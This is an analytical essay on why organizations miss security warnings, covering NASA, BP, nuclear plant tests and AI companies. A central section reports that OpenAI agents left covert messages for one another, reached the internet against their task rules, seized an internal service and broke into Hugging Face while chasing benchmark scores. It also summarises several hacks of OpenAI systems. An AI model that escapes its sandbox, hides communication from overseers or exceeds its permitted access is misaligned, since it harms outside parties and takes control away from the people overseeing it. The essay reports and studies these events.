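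For a later study, *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees about concerns they had not raised with their bosses. Most could recall at least one (85%, according to *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, a summary by the Institute for Public Relations). The sample was small and the question covered a whole working life, so the result shows that silence is a common experience but not how often it hides a serious problem.

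Silence and defensive routines need different remedies. If employees are silent, the company has to persuade them that speaking is safe and worthwhile. If managers already receive warnings and suppress them, encouraging people to speak won't help much. It may even do harm, because employees who see a colleague's warning suppressed will learn to keep quiet.

Ignored warnings are easier to document than concerns that employees never raise, which leave no evidence. Someone who warns a manager usually leaves an email, or at least people who remember the meeting, and a journalist may later find them. Press reports about ignored warnings therefore come from companies where at least some people spoke up. A company with no such reports may handle warnings well, or its staff may have stopped giving them.

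### Resistance that assessors earn

Assessors can also provoke resistance by the way they work, though Johnston and Argyris both tend to fault the people who receive bad news. Pienta, Thatcher and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of The Unintended Consequences of Vulnerability Assessments*, worked with one organization's cybersecurity unit to study how employees react to being tested. The unit's tactics included scanning employees' email and sending fake phishing messages, which imitate the emails criminals use to steal passwords.

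The researchers asked people to respond to written scenarios, held interviews afterwards, and then surveyed the organization's employees and an outside panel. They found that the security unit's tests often made employees feel betrayed. The unit is supposed to protect staff, so employees can take a test as a breach of trust if they see it as harmful, for example by singling them out as security risks. Those who felt betrayed were more inclined to resist by avoiding the unit, abandoning its policies and technologies, or even sabotaging them.

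These results come from tests of people, and they rely largely on what respondents said they felt and would do. A manager who receives a list of software flaws hasn't fallen for a trick, so he has less reason to feel betrayed. He may still feel singled out if everybody knows whose software it was.

The Oak Ridge secretaries were wrong about the main danger, but it wasn't irrational to want Feynman to stay away. He had spent months secretly reading numbers off his colleagues' locks, mostly for fun, and he kept a list of them on a piece of paper inside the lock of his own cabinet. A spy who found that list would have had two-thirds of the combination to many other cabinets.

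### Defensiveness, disagreement and overload

A company that dismisses a warning may be protecting itself from embarrassment. Its managers may instead understand the warning but decide that something else matters more, or they may have so many warnings that nobody has read this one properly. Each explanation leads to different expectations about how managers will behave.

| Explanation | What managers would probably do | What would count against it |
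|---|---|---|
| Defensiveness | Criticize the person who gave the warning, or keep changing their reasons for doing nothing | They quickly accept other findings that are just as embarrassing |
| Disagreement about priorities | Accept that the weakness exists and say what matters more | They never weighed the risk, or they refuse to reconsider when it grows |
| Overload | Neglect harmless and embarrassing reports alike, but act fast once the right person reads one | Embarrassing reports wait much longer than others |

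A real case can involve all three. Managers decide how many people to hire to read reports, so overload may result from an earlier decision about priorities.

Overload has become a more plausible explanation for ignored bug reports since AI made them easy to produce. Leong reported in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (2026) that machine-generated reports were overwhelming security teams, and that a valuable report to Apple had got lost among them. An overwhelmed team might ignore a genuine report without feeling threatened by it.

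Most of the public evidence about how AI companies treat warnings concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It is the only AI company whose staff and outside critics have described managers' reactions in much detail, perhaps because it reacts worse than its rivals, or perhaps because it is better known and more of its employees talk to reporters. Other companies have had security problems too. In October 2026, for example, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems.

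### Early warnings about theft

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about GPT-4, the company's most advanced model at the time. OpenAI did not tell the public, which learned of the breach from The New York Times in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). According to Blaze Media's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, the company kept quiet because the hacker had stolen no customer data. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not consider the breach a threat to national security.

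Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed about the danger. He warned in an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the breach, he shared the memo with some board members. Three unnamed people gave these details to Reuters, whose report appeared in The Indian Express. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had reached only messaging channels open to the whole company.

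OpenAI's replies mostly address the threat (who the hacker was and what he took), while Aschenbrenner was worried about the vulnerability. If one person with no government behind him could read those messages, a foreign intelligence service probably could too, so the hacker's amateur status was not very reassuring. OpenAI's point about the channels means that the hacker did not reach the most restricted material, but also that details of GPT-4 were where every employee could read them.

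OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner. He has said publicly that the memo was part of the reason, but a company spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told The New York Times that the dismissal was unrelated to the memo. If he is right, his dismissal is the closest parallel to the colonel's treatment of Feynman, though much harsher. Each side has an interest in its own version, and nobody has published records that could settle it. The decision not to disclose the breach looks more like a judgement about priorities, since OpenAI gave reasonable grounds for it.

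Weeks before the breach became public, the founders of Gladstone AI, which advises US federal agencies on AI, described what they had learned from interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. They had conducted the interviews for an investigation that they coordinated with the State Department. They told The Washington Times (2024) that some companies' assessments of their own security were "totally untethered to reality" as far as national security was concerned. As an example, they described staff who took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks and worked on AI models there.

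An insider also told Gladstone about a security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft. The official reasoned that no Chinese company had released a model as good as his lab's, so nobody could have stolen the lab's work. Gladstone's founders were baffled that anyone would expect spies to reveal what they had stolen.

The official's evidence was not worthless, but it was weak. Say that he starts by thinking theft is as likely as not, and that a thief would release a matching model publicly only 20% of the time. If there has been no theft, he is certain to see no such model. If there has been one, he still has an 80% chance of seeing none. His estimate of the probability of theft should therefore fall from 50% to about 44%:

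0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.44

These figures are invented, but the official would need a much more boastful thief to justify having no concern at all.

His mistake could have been defensive, since it spared him from finding out how exposed the lab was. It could equally have been ignorance about espionage, as Gladstone's founders presented it. The story reached the newspaper third-hand, from an unnamed insider at an unnamed lab. Gladstone protected its sources by not linking any problem to a particular company, so no company could answer the specific charges. Google DeepMind said it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The State Department said Gladstone's assessment did not represent the government's views.

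### Two employees' emails about testing

In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

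This account comes from a New York Times investigation, which the Indian newspaper DT Next republished. The two employees are anonymous, but reporters saw the messages, so the account does not rely on memory alone. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognized "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development.

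The executives' reply fits a disagreement about priorities better than the other explanations. They read the emails, so they weren't too busy to notice. They gave the release date as their reason, and reportedly did not deny the problem or attack the employees.

It is harder to say whether the disagreement was reasonable. Companies work to deadlines, and they would release very little if managers delayed a release for every email that raised a concern. But the answer also depends on whether the executives weighed the drawbacks of delay against the possible harm from an escape, and the messages the Times described do not show whether they did.

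There may also have been a defensive routine. Inviting concerns through an official channel while setting a schedule that leaves no time to act on them sends the kind of mixed message Argyris described. But the later steps, in which people come to treat the subject as undiscussable, are missing. Staff had not yet stopped raising it. Two employees told the Times that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that managers had brushed their questions aside or acted too slowly each time.

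The warning looks prophetic in hindsight. According to Scientific American (2026), OpenAI conceded in July that the incident showed a need to strengthen "monitoring during internal testing", which is close to what the employees had asked for. But employees of a large company send many warnings, and journalists have little reason to look for those that were not followed by an incident. We would need to see both kinds to judge how well executives sort good warnings from bad ones.

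More monitoring might not have been enough either, because staff misjudged a warning they did receive. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents, and the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Two reports from outside researchers

A company can't fire outside researchers, and they can publish what they find if it ignores them, but they can still annoy it. In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They exploited a flaw in the software that runs OpenAI's public discussion forum, then collected login tokens, which keep users signed in, and used them to reach employees' other accounts. One account was connected to OpenAI's private code. To prove they had access,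 the researchers submitted a proposed change to the code and then stopped.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a messaging channel shared with Hacktron that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. Reporters for The New York Times saw copies of the exchange. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers, said, "We just felt like they were angry at us." Stuckey later apologized, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. The company said it thanked the researchers and had narrowed what the forum's login tokens could do.

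Stuckey's remark is among the better-documented signs of defensiveness at any AI company. Stuckey was responsible for the systems the researchers had just broken into, and criticized their conduct. But OpenAI fixed the flaw on its side within about 14 hours of the report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. In a blog post that CBS News quoted in *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, Hacktron praised the company's "fast resolution". The Times, however, reported that OpenAI at first disregarded what outside researchers told it. Both accounts may be partly true. Hacktron also had a reason to be polite in public, since it makes its money from companies like OpenAI.

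According to one of Johnston's maxims, the angrier people get at the idea of vulnerabilities, the worse their security is. The Hacktron case only partly fits this maxim. The security was poor enough for three people to get through it in 72 hours, but OpenAI fixed it quickly despite the annoyance.

OpenAI may also have had a fair complaint. The researchers had taken over real employees' accounts and reached a private code repository. According to India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*, the company said its reward covered only flaws in its own systems, not those in the forum software, which another firm makes. Reporters have not said exactly what Stuckey objected to. If he meant that the researchers could have proved their point without entering staff accounts, that is an ordinary disagreement about method.

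Such disagreements are hard for assessors to avoid, because demonstrating a flaw is more convincing than describing it but also gives the firm something to object to. Feynman faced the same difficulty with the colonel, who wouldn't believe his safe was weak until Feynman opened it, and then decided that Feynman was the problem.

In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies the security of Apple computers, reported a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac application. The application's parts check one another's digital signatures to confirm that OpenAI made them. One part accepted commands without checking them and could pass them on to the main program. Another check looked at which program had launched the request and which program had launched that program. The researchers got around this check by launching the same component three times in a row, according to Infobae's *OpenAI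 corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). An attacker could then read a user's entire chat history.

Patrick Wardle of Objective-See told the Times that the report languished in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, all of whom he found responsive. OpenAI fixed the flaw that month and paid the foundation $500, which Wardle considered low for a flaw this serious. An OpenAI spokesman said the company was continuing to improve its security practices but acknowledged that it had to act faster.

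Overload fits these facts best. A company protecting its pride would not have become helpful as soon as Wardle reached a senior person, especially one whose own department looked bad. The small payment could reflect an honest disagreement about severity, because an attacker first had to get malicious software onto the victim's computer. Infobae found no sign that anyone had used the flaw before OpenAI fixed it.

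But overload does not entirely excuse OpenAI. A researcher without friends at the company might have waited much longer. Its Mac application had also exposed private conversations before. In July 2024 Fortune reported that the application was storing them unencrypted, which OpenAI fixed after an engineer pointed it out publicly. By 2026 the company had reason to look carefully at reports about the application.

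Some reports are hard to judge even when someone reads them. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, told OpenAI that ChatGPT had shown him other users' private information. In *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), he writes that his report was not properly assessed at first, but that reviewers later reopened it, gave it the highest priority and paid him $2,000. Uzonyi points out that this kind of output could be a real leak or something the model made up. A reviewer who has seen many invented names and addresses could reasonably dismiss a real one. This is his own account of a single case, but the problem he describes has nothing to do with pride, and makers of ordinary software rarely face it.

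### Years of complaints

Reuters published the broadest account in November 2026, reporting that OpenAI staff had been complaining about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people told Reuters that employees had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

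One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one large store, so anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their work. Three of Reuters' sources said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its test environments. Staff often altered those tools for their own purposes, and nobody consistently checked whether the changes were safe.

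OpenAI replied to some of these points in detail. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls, that the main store does not contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said OpenAI invests heavily in security because it is one of the most targeted organizations in the world. She added that the company's recent actions "show that program doing its job".

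The company used the word "now" in its answer on tool reviews, so the sources could still have been right about the past. Widmann's last remark is harder to assess because she didn't name a specific action. She may have been referring to a recording device that OpenAI said in October it had found. One of its engineers had allegedly hidden it in an executive conference room. Finding a hidden microphone is a success for a security department, but it also means that someone managed to plant one. A firm that treats every incident it discovers as proof that its security works will struggle to learn from any of them.

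Overload alone is a poor explanation when leaders have heard the same complaint for several years, because they have had time to hire more people. A steady preference for speed is a better one. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote under his own name that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In his account, they understand the danger and accept it because of their competitors. Open access to code also helps researchers learn from one another's work, and many of them are used to sharing it from their time at universities.

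The evidence for outright defensiveness is weaker. Reuters' sources described managers with other priorities, but did not report that those managers punished people for complaining or refused to discuss the subject. The sources are also anonymous, and some former employees may have left on bad terms. Reuters' five sources may include one or both of the employees in the Times investigation, so the two reports may represent fewer than seven people.

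OpenAI has since partly changed course. One of the sources said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. That was a month after the Hugging Face break-in became public, and years after the first complaints. Another of Johnston's maxims is that organizations don't fix serious vulnerabilities until somebody has exploited them with catastrophic results. The break-in was not catastrophic, but on the public record it seems to have prompted more change at OpenAI than complaints from its own employees had.

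## How known weaknesses come to be accepted as normal

Some firms know about a weakness, discuss it openly and keep operating with it until it causes a disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), described one way this happens, which she called the normalization of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and they come to treat the departure as acceptable. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

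### The Challenger launch decision

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint to keep burning gas from escaping. Engineers had not expected the gas to damage the rings, but on some flights it eroded the first ring in the pair.

They had no way to read the condition of the rings during a flight, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, so they learned about the damage only after the shuttle came back. NASA, the US space agency, then went through the same cycle each time:

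1. Engineers found damage that they had not predicted.
2. They formally recorded it as a possible danger.
3. They analysed it and concluded that it was tolerable, partly because the second ring would hold if the first one failed.
4. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again.
5. It returned safely, so the worst damage so far became part of what engineers expected.

Because of the last step, engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, instead of with the original design. Suppose a team will tolerate damage up to 25% worse than the worst it has seen. After five such steps it will be tolerating about three times as much as at the start, though no single decision looked like a large change:

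1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 3.05

These figures are invented, but Vaughan described the same kind of drift at NASA to the documentary maker Retro Report. She said staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". The agency waived its own requirements for the rings instead of halting flights to redesign the joint.

The night before the Challenger launch was unusually cold. Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could keep the O-rings from sealing, but they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how faith in the second ring had reduced a firm limit of 53°F to a vaguer idea that colder was worse.

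NASA's safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. Shuttles had flown 24 times before that launch. Even if every flight had carried a 3% chance of disaster, the agency would still have had almost an even chance of getting through all 24:

0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48

Relaxing a standard can be reasonable. The first version may have been a cautious guess, and engineers ought to revise it when they learn more. But they should base the change on measurements of how much damage a part can take, not only on the fact that it has survived so far. NASA's engineers ran tests and made repairs, which makes their confidence easier to understand, but they knew little about how the shuttle's O-rings behaved in the cold.

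Vaughan found that NASA's staff had followed every procedure. In her account, as Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarizes it, nobody knowingly risked lives. Before her book, many people had blamed managers for knowingly risking the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Another popular explanation, according to Astronomy, was groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement.

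Following the rules is a weaker defence when an agency can waive them itself. Vaughan's account also doesn't rule out schedule pressure, which could have made each analysis a little more generous. But her account explains why NASA had already flown with damaged O-rings for years, which a last-minute gamble does not.

### Nothing to hide

Unlike people caught in a defensive routine, NASA's staff discussed the O-rings openly in formal reviews and recorded their decisions. If an outsider had asked about the damage, they could have shown those records and explained why they considered it safe to fly. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

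The two problems therefore need different remedies. Protecting employees who speak up can weaken a defensive routine, but it does little good if employees believe that nothing is wrong. In that case, the firm needs someone to compare its current practice with its original standard. That person should probably not have taken part in the earlier decisions, because anyone who approved the last exception will find the next one easier to approve.

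A firm's assessment of its own security can be candid and still be wrong. Staff may have found a weakness, recorded it and told their managers, but the firm may then have come to accept it as normal. A register of "accepted risks" can look like evidence of good management even if nobody has reconsidered the entries for years.

### Columbia

NASA redesigned the booster joints and reorganized its safety work after Challenger. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch and hit its left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. Columbia broke up, and all seven people on board died.

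The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that NASA's design rules did not allow the shuttle's external tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle. Foam came off on most flights anyway. Because the shuttles kept returning, NASA came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights instead of a danger to the crew. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit a booster. It came from the same part of the tank as the piece that later struck Columbia. NASA launched another shuttle the next month.

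While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The board observed that engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. Without the photographs, the engineers had little chance of proving the danger. The board concluded that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had.

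Vaughan helped the board compare the two accidents, so its report is not fully independent support for her theory. The resemblance is still hard to dismiss. NASA had repaired the joint that failed in 1986 but continued to treat survival as proof of safety. Vaughan's book had been in print for seven years by the time of the second accident, which suggests that learning about normalization of deviance is not enough to prevent it.

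### Texas City

In March 2005 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting part of the plant. The liquid escaped and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that the liquid had risen abnormally high during most start-ups of the tower in the previous five years. Managers had not investigated these as near misses. As at NASA, operators had repeatedly departed from procedures without serious harm.

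BP's improving personal-injury rate, which counts events such as falls and cuts, also made the refinery look safe. But ladder training, for example, can reduce that rate without making a tower less likely to overflow. In 2007, an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken the improvement for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

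BP had information about the larger danger. Months before the explosion, consultants surveyed the refinery's workers and found that many feared a catastrophe. The site's safety plan for 2005 included a warning that someone could be killed there within the next year or two. Normalization therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because some people at the refinery did not regard its condition as normal. The Chemical Safety Board also blamed cost-cutting, which managers chose.

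A technology company could make the same mistake by counting lost laptops or the employees who click on fake phishing emails. Those figures are useful, but they measure frequent, minor failures and are almost no help in judging whether a powerful model could get out of a test environment.

### The road to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case in AI that might involve normalization of deviance. OpenAI had been training and testing models as agents, which could carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents worked in closed test environments called sandboxes. Some tasks allowed limited internet access, but many allowed none.

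OpenAI set out the sequence of events in a technical report on August 26:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving one another messages in an internal service that supplies software | No response reported |
| By May 26 | Used the same service to reach the internet without permission | A team noticed the messages and the internet access |
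| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the service | Investigated an alert, traced it to a security test and let the test continue |
| July 4–7 | Used the service so heavily that it stopped working | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| July 8–13 | Returned to the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice the break-in |
| July 19–21 | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated a new alert, stopped the test, and disclosed the company's role in the break-in |

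The agents were trying to do well on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks searched for help elsewhere and ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer, still unaware that its own models were responsible.

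In early July, OpenAI's staff removed the login details the agents had shared, blocked a known flaw and reported it to the company that makes the software. But some of the agents had been trained while the improvised message board existed, and they built a new one on July 8, the day after testing resumed. The staff had closed one route without asking why the agents kept looking for others, much as NASA's engineers had repaired one joint at a time.

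According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. WIRED reported that Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, had written earlier in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". Yet the staff who responded to the June 27 alert had identified the message board, and another team had seen activity on it a month earlier. This information had not reached the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

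The public learned this only gradually. After OpenAI's executives spoke at a security conference in early August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had discovered the messages in early July. The technical report later dated the first sighting to late May. The July date may have reflected what the executives knew at the time of the incident, but it made the company appear to have had less warning than it did.

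### What OpenAI says it should have noticed

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post about the report published on the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which admits a failure and not just that an earlier response was possible. OpenAI also conceded in the post that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on contributed to the incident.

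OpenAI has since changed how it handles such warnings. It is writing rules for which kinds of model behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. It is also extending a system that monitors models' written reasoning. That system was not running on the tests involved in the break-in, but OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

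The most important change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June 27, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. The Columbia board thought NASA's managers had put the burden of proof on the wrong people.

The rule would probably have applied on June 27 if the alert had counted as severe, because it was not a false alarm and staff had correctly traced it to real activity by the agents. But the rule depends on how OpenAI classifies alerts, and that standard can drift too. If most pauses turn out to be unnecessary, staff will be under pressure to put fewer and fewer alerts in the top category. OpenAI could guard against this by recording every change to the categories and having someone outside the testing teams review the record.

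### What critics say is missing

WIRED pointed out that OpenAI has not explained why employees who knew about the message board didn't tell Stuckey or other security leaders. When its reporters asked, a spokesperson repeated the statement about hindsight. OpenAI also hasn't explained why its monitoring didn't raise an alert until July 5, although the service had stopped working late on July 4.

Some security specialists were harsher. The security team did not add monitoring after it knew that agents were exploiting the service, which Jake Williams, a faculty member at the research firm IANS, called "nothing short of negligence". His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit welcomed the report but thought it made OpenAI look worse, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). She also criticized OpenAI for telling other companies to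 learn from the incident without saying what they should do.

The public account of the decisions OpenAI's staff made in May and June comes almost entirely from the company, because an independent review did not cover those months. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, about 1,300 records of what its agents had done and thought. But Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13. That was a sensible period for studying the agents, since it covered the break-in.

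OpenAI says it is still reviewing them. More may also emerge from outside, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, according to Axios.

### A shifted standard or an overloaded team?

Vaughan's theory fits some of this evidence. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that "we always try to patch them". NASA likewise found a fault in the O-rings, repaired it and carried on. OpenAI also describes cheating by models as a long-standing, industry-wide problem. Staff who expect models to cheat may not see another unauthorized connection as an emergency.

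After the break-in, OpenAI found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more during one of the training runs behind the main model. That resembles the growing damage to NASA's O-rings, but OpenAI had not measured the trend before then, so its staff could not have decided to accept it.

The comparison with NASA is weak in other ways. NASA formally reviewed and accepted the damage over several years. OpenAI's first two signals came about a month apart, and the company attributes them to an "internal team" and to on-call staff, who may have been different people. OpenAI has not described any analysis that found unauthorized internet access to be tolerable. Its security leaders could not have accepted a risk they didn't know about, although more junior staff might have.

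The staff may simply have been overloaded, and an overloaded team can make bad choices without having lowered its standards. According to The Decoder, four people told Reuters that OpenAI often ran many tests at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The system that ran the tests was also not monitored by default. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described similar pressure on people who evaluate AI models across the industry.

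OpenAI suggests a third possibility when it says that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A researcher might have seen the messages as an odd result of training, while a security engineer might have seen the June alert as normal activity from a hacking test. If so, neither would have been lowering a standard, because OpenAI had no clear standard for this kind of event. IANS recommends that companies define in advance when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes an incident.

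These explanations can overlap. A company that has run poorly monitored tests for months without harm may stop seeing the missing monitoring as a gap, in which case it has come to accept its overload as normal. Employees had warned executives about monitoring during tests, so at least some employees still saw it as a problem.

Based on the public evidence, unclear categories and poor communication explain the missed signals at least as well as a shift in what was considered acceptable. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7 looks most like what Vaughan described, because OpenAI had just found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and the company treated the repair as sufficient. Even in that case, the leaders involved had only part of the information.

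OpenAI probably has records that could settle much of this. The most useful would be the May team's messages about what it had seen and the on-call staff's notes from June 27. A comment that agents "always do this" would suggest that the standard had shifted. If staff moved straight on to another alert without discussing the risk, overload would be more likely. Messages in which each team assumed the other was responsible would point to unclear categories.

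OpenAI could also compare how it handled similar escapes over time. If staff stopped the test after each of the first few escapes but later let tests continue, even on quiet days, their standard would have loosened. If they still stopped tests on quiet days and missed escapes only on busy ones, hiring more people might solve the problem. Any written exceptions to the rules on internet access would also help show whether the standard had loosened, especially if each one cited the last.

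### Judging the signals in hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. This hindsight bias affects every case here, because investigators looked for early signals only after a disaster. As with the OpenAI employees' emails, similar cases that ended harmlessly are missing. The cases here therefore show that normalization of deviance can precede a disaster, but not how often it does.

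Hindsight makes the signals OpenAI received look clearer than they were. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he could see how a company might miss a tiny share of its agents leaving messages in file names. That is a fair defence of anyone who never saw the messages, but a weaker one for the team that saw them in May and the staff who traced the June alert to the message board.

OpenAI had also set some of the relevant standards in advance. It had barred the agents from the internet in many tasks, so an agent that got online during one of them had broken a rule even if it harmed no one. Two weeks before the break-in, one of OpenAI's engineers had publicly described the company's precautions against almost exactly this kind of escape, according to The Stack. Somebody should have reported the May sighting to the security leaders, regardless of what happened in July. It is harder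 to judge whether staff should have stopped the test on June 27, because that depends on what else they were seeing that week.

OpenAI could test this by giving the May and June records to experienced security staff from other companies who don't know the case. It would have to remove identifying details and mix in records of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. If most reviewers would have stopped the June test but not the activity behind the harmless alerts, the signal was clear enough to act on at the time. If they would have stopped nearly everything or nearly nothing, OpenAI's staff had a harder decision than the timeline makes it look.

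## How self-ratings compare with outside tests

OpenAI's records might explain how one company missed its own warnings, but measuring how far organizations in general overrate their security requires comparing their own claims with what outsiders find. US nuclear power plants are a good place to start, because their regulator staged mock attacks on all of them, not only on those it suspected of weak security.

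### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear plants in the United States and approves a security plan for each one. In 1991 it began the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation, a programme that tested whether guards could carry out those plans. Mock attackers tried to reach enough safety equipment to make a reactor core overheat, and the guards tried to stop them. The NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice.

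By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the attackers had won at 27 of them (47%), according to Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. Edwin Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter nuclear security. The NRC had approved the plans at all of these plants, so approval was a poor predictor of what would happen in an attack.

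GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) covers the whole programme. GAO, which audits the government for the US Congress, read the reports on all 80 evaluations up to 2001. Each evaluation included several exercises, and GAO counted the evaluations in which the attackers won at least one exercise.

| Defences used in the test | Evaluations | Attackers won at least once |
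|---|---|---|
| Strengthened beforehand | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |
| All | 80 | 29 (36%) |

Some of the plants in the second row had probably prepared too, so defences on an ordinary day may have been even weaker than the table suggests. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations involved more guards than the security plan required, and that the reports often left this out. If he was right, at most 28 of the 80 evaluations had no extra guards, so at least 7 of the 35 in the second row had them.

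The attackers were not very formidable either. GAO found that plants used off-duty guards and managers, who had no training in terrorist tactics and sometimes had an interest in losing. Lyman remembers a tougher programme, in which the NRC provided the attackers and former special forces gave advice. Both agree that the NRC chose what to test, and it never tested everything that plants were supposed to withstand. The official in charge told GAO that a full test would have produced so many failures that the programme might have ended.

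Nuclear plants reported far fewer security problems when they assessed themselves than government inspectors found. The plants sent security data to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) every three months. In 2000, only 4 of the 104 licensed reactors reported a problem serious enough to need a follow-up inspection, and none did from 2001 through the first half of 2003. NRC inspectors recorded 72 violations during 2000 and 2001. At one plant, an inspector found a guard who slept on duty for more than half an hour. At another, a guard had falsified records to show that he had checked doors when he was somewhere else.

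These figures are not directly comparable. The rules required plants to report only the most serious problems, and the self-assessments covered equipment, staff screening and fitness for duty, not the ability to fight off an attack, so a plant could truthfully report no problems and still lose a mock battle. The NRC also classed all 72 violations as too minor to need a written reply, and told GAO that GAO's examples were "relatively minor issues".

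But after September 11, 2001, the NRC suspended its regular security inspections and mock attacks, and relied on plants' self-assessments to decide where to look for serious problems. It received no reports of serious problems for nearly two years. A low number of reports doesn't always mean that things are going well, since Amy Edmondson found that better-led hospital teams reported more errors.

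### The industry's offer to test itself

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* reported that some in the industry complained about the cost of the mock attacks, while others said the tests had improved their security. The NRC cancelled the programme in 1998. David Orrik, who ran it, objected formally, and the dispute reached the press. That November the NRC (1998) announced that its chairman had ordered staff to restart the tests, beginning with the 11 plants they had not yet tested.

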